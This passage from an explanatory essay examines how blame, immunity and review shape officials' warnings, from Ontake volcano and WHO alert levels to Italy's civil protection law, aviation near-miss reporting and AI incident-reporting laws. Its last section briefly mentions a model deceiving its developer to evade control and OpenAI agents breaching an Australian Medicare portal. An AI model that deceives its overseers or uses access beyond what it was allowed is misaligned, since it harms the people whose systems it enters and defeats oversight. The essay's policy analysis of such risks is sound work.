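*Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* estimates when a level 2 closure would have been worthwhile. On a fine autumn Saturday, losing the hike cost each person about $100. At $10 million per life, closure made sense if a hiker's risk of death that day was above 1 in 100,000. About a fifth of the hikers on the mountain died, and hikers were exposed for only about a fifth of the day, so an eruption at a random hour had about a 1 in 25 chance of killing a given hiker. Closure was therefore worthwhile if the chance of an eruption that day was above 1 in 4,000, which is equivalent to about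 2.3 percent over three months.

The Japan Meteorological Agency did not raise the alert, mainly because it had detected far fewer low-frequency earthquakes than before a harmless eruption in 2007. In 2022 a Japanese court criticised the agency for not examining the data more carefully, but rejected the bereaved families' claim because it could not conclude that a proper review would have led to the crater being closed in time. The agency has since replaced the needlessly reassuring name of alert level 1 with "Potential for Increased Activity".

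A study cited in the same paper found that almost 80 percent of eruptions, like Ontake's, came without a prior change in alert level. Poor monitoring explains some of these cases, and not every alert scheme is meant to forecast eruptions. Still, giving officials an easy step does not ensure that they take it.

In 2024 the World Health Organization's members amended the International Health Regulations to add a higher level of emergency. Under the old rules, the director-general could only choose whether to declare an international emergency. Since September 2025 the director-general can also declare a "pandemic emergency" for a communicable disease that has spread widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social and economic disruption. In 2009 this would have let Margaret Chan, then director-general, keep the emergency in force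 without using the word "pandemic", which activated plans for a much deadlier virus.

The new alert level would have helped less with Ebola in 2014, when WHO needed a milder warning that West African governments would resent less. Earlier drafts of the amendments included an "early action alert" below the emergency level, but negotiators dropped it. The level they added is at the top of the scale, where a false alarm does the most political damage. The United States has rejected the amendments, so they do not bind it.

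### Judging the process

A reviewer can ask whether an official weighed the evidence properly, regardless of the outcome. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose preferred answer they don't know. The audience must also care about accuracy and about how people reached their decision. Almost none of these conditions hold for a minister facing a furious public after a flood. McGraw and colleagues cite related research in which people whose audience judged them by outcomes were more likely to shift towards what that audience wanted.

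Reviewing how a decision was made should reduce the blame for both false alarms and missed warnings when the decision was sound. It may also improve estimates of the danger, but there is good evidence that outcomes should count as well. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, published in 2017, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability. People who were accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than people who were accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. The second group was better at sharing what they knew.

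The two findings are easier to reconcile if reviewers judge officials and forecasters differently. A tournament or a weather service's daily forecasts produce enough outcomes to separate skill from luck. A mayor may face only one serious flood in her career, so reviewers should judge her mainly by what she knew and did. A weakness of this approach is that a careless official can still produce orderly records.

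To protect policymakers themselves, McGraw and colleagues also propose that the US Department of Homeland Security, which then answered to 108 congressional committees and subcommittees, appoint some of them for life or for fixed terms, as governments do with judges. Nobody has tested the idea. If secure tenure reduced blame for false alarms and missed warnings equally, a purely selfish official would decide as before, but one with some conscience would move closer to the social threshold. Secure tenure would also make it harder to remove officials who were bad at the job.

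### Protection from the courts

In December 2005, when governments were preparing for bird flu, the US Congress passed the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, or PREP Act, a much broader successor to the August 1976 law that got the swine flu vaccine bottled. Once the health secretary issues a declaration, the people who make, distribute or administer an emergency vaccine or drug, and the officials who plan its use, are immune from almost all lawsuits over injuries it causes. The exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which requires more than recklessness.

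The act reduces liability for acting but mostly leaves liability for failing to act unchanged, which should lower the personal threshold for acting. After Covid-19, many American courts held that it did not protect nursing homes accused of simply failing to keep residents safe. The 1976 law is still the clearest evidence that such protection works. But under the act, injured people lose their right to sue and must apply to a compensation programme instead, usually within a year of treatment. By mid-2024 the programme had received more than 13,000 Covid-19 claims and had decided only about a quarter of them, according to the US Government Accountability Office.

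It is less certain how Italy's new law on civil protection will change who is blamed. Politicians began pressing for it after a falling tree killed a volunteer, Giuseppe De Paoli, while he was inspecting storm damage in the village of Preone in July 2023. Friuli Oggi's *Riforma della Protezione civile, sì del Senato* reports that a court sentenced the mayor and the local coordinator to a year each, and that other mayors feared people would refuse such posts. Parliament approved the law in October 2026, with effect from 8 December.

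The text, in Camera dei Deputati's *Disposizioni in materia di protezione civile* (2026), has three main protections for people accused of negligent crimes:

- They escape punishment if they followed official guidelines or, where there are none, good practice, as long as these suited the case.
- Volunteers otherwise answer only for gross negligence. Mayors and professional staff have this protection only during urgent emergency work.
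- Judges must take into account scientific uncertainty, how foreseeable the event was, the urgency, and the data and staff available.

Lavori Pubblici's *Protezione civile* (2026) points out that the gross-negligence rule does not automatically cover prevention, planning or warnings. A mayor deciding whether to warn a town must therefore rely mainly on the guidelines, which the government has a year to write. Until then, her protection depends on "good practice" that nobody has clearly defined. The instruction to judges is sensible, but a similar attempt to correct for hindsight did not significantly change mock jurors' judgments in Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment.

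Officials face manslaughter charges when people die, and false alarms seldom kill anyone. Broad immunity may therefore reduce the penalty for a missed warning more than the penalty for a false alarm. If an official's penalty for a missed warning is four times her penalty for a false alarm, halving only the first raises the probability of disaster at which she would issue a warning from 20 to 33 percent. The law would then make her slower to warn people. Immunity could have the opposite effect where officials mainly fear deaths during the response, as at Preone or on the roads before Hurricane Rita.

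### Does protection also shelter negligence?

President Sergio Mattarella signed the Italian law but wrote to parliament about this danger. LaPresse's *Mattarella firma la legge sulla protezione civile ma scrive alle Camere* (2026) quotes his complaint that the exemption covers even gross negligence. He wrote that exemptions for other professions cover only a lack of skill, while this one also covers carelessness and recklessness. His objection is strong, but the exemption applies only to someone who followed suitable guidance, which a grossly careless official usually won't have done.

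Evidence from medicine is mixed. American soldiers could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, while their families could. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference in a 2019 study and found that doctors spent about 5 percent less on hospital patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to the patients' health. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that patient safety generally worsened after five states capped malpractice damages. Doctors treat patients one at a time and professional bodies oversee them, so neither result transfers easily to a mayor's decisions about a flood.

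The objection is most convincing against unconditional immunity. Protection that depends on following an agreed procedure can expose negligence better than blame after a disaster does. If a careless official does nothing whenever the chance of a flood is 5 percent, a flood will expose her on about one such night in twenty, but a reviewer who compares the forecasts with her log can catch her every time.

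Suppose the flood-prone town adopts such a scheme. The town's social threshold for evacuating is a 1 percent chance of a flood. The official cares only about blame, and she receives 4 units for a missed warning and 1 for a false alarm, so without the scheme she waits until the chance reaches 20 percent. Under the scheme, the town sets a trigger at 1 percent, and independent forecasters estimate the chance of a flood. If she evacuates at or above the trigger and no flood comes, a public statement of support reduces her blame to 0.1 units. If she ignores the trigger without a good reason, a reviewer reprimands her, which adds 0.1 units whether or not the river floods.

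| Chance of flood | Expected blame now: evacuate / wait | Expected blame under the scheme: evacuate / wait | Decision now | Decision under the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 1.00 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.02 | Waits | Waits |
| 1 percent | 0.99 / 0.04 | 0.10 / 0.14 | Waits | Evacuates |
| 5 percent | 0.95 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.30 | Waits | Evacuates |

Her threshold falls to exactly 1 percent. Support after false alarms accounts for most of the drop, since it would lower her threshold to 2.4 percent on its own. The small reprimand accounts for the rest. On a night with a 5 percent chance of flooding, the scheme saves society 40 million on average.

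The scheme depends on honest forecasters. If they are afraid of causing an evacuation, they can report 0.9 percent when they believe 2 percent. The official will wait, the log will show nothing wrong, and even hundreds of nights without a flood would not prove that the forecasts were too low. The town could check their forecasts of ordinary high water, which happens often enough to reveal a habit of understating the risk.

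### Reporting without punishment

Aviation regulators protect people who report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ground after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could ground them. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, took over collecting the reports and removed names from them.

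A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots with a recent record of violations, and the FAA can still record that the pilot broke the rule. These limits answer much of the objection that such protection excuses negligence. The protection mainly changes how the regulator estimates danger, by bringing in reports of near misses that nobody would otherwise admit to.

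Pilots, controllers and others have filed more than two million reports, so people evidently trust the system. Flying has also become much safer, but nobody can separate the effect of the reports from the effects of better aircraft, training and navigation. Voluntary reports also cannot show how common a problem is, and they help only if someone acts on them. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found more than 15,000 close approaches between planes and helicopters around the airport in a little over three years.

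### Deadlines and whistleblowers in AI

Lawmakers regulating AI have relied more on legal requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble it, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines.

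| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency office, or a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office |

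These rules raise the penalty for withholding a warning and give governments better information about the danger. It is too early to say whether they work, but the 2026 accidents reveal some gaps. Most of California's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to evade control in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal probably fits none of these categories. The American laws also do not require a company to tell the victim.

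The deadlines also start when a company learns of an incident, so they would not have made OpenAI discover the Medicare breach any sooner. A company that monitors its agents less will also have fewer incidents to report. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. For a company of that size, damage to its reputation matters far more than the fine.

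Employees can fill some of these gaps if they are protected from retaliation. California protects staff whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities or a manager. Large developers there must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is wider and includes contractors and former staff.

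All three protect an employee who had reasonable grounds for her report but turned out to be wrong, which makes a false alarm less risky for the person who raises it. But they protect people who pass on a warning, whereas the engineer on the night shift has to decide whether to shut something down. If she stops the agents and no attack was under way, a whistleblower law probably won't protect her job. Her employer would have to give her that protection, ideally with a written trigger like the town's.

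Outside evaluators could make it harder for a company to ignore its own warning signs. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

An evaluator whom the company chooses, pays and can dismiss has her own threshold for raising an alarm. She may lose the contract over a false alarm, while a clean report gives the company useful reassurance. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them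 from a central fund and had a second team check their work. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. AI companies have far fewer qualified evaluators to choose from, and their models are harder to measure than factory emissions, but a common fund could start paying evaluators before better tests exist.
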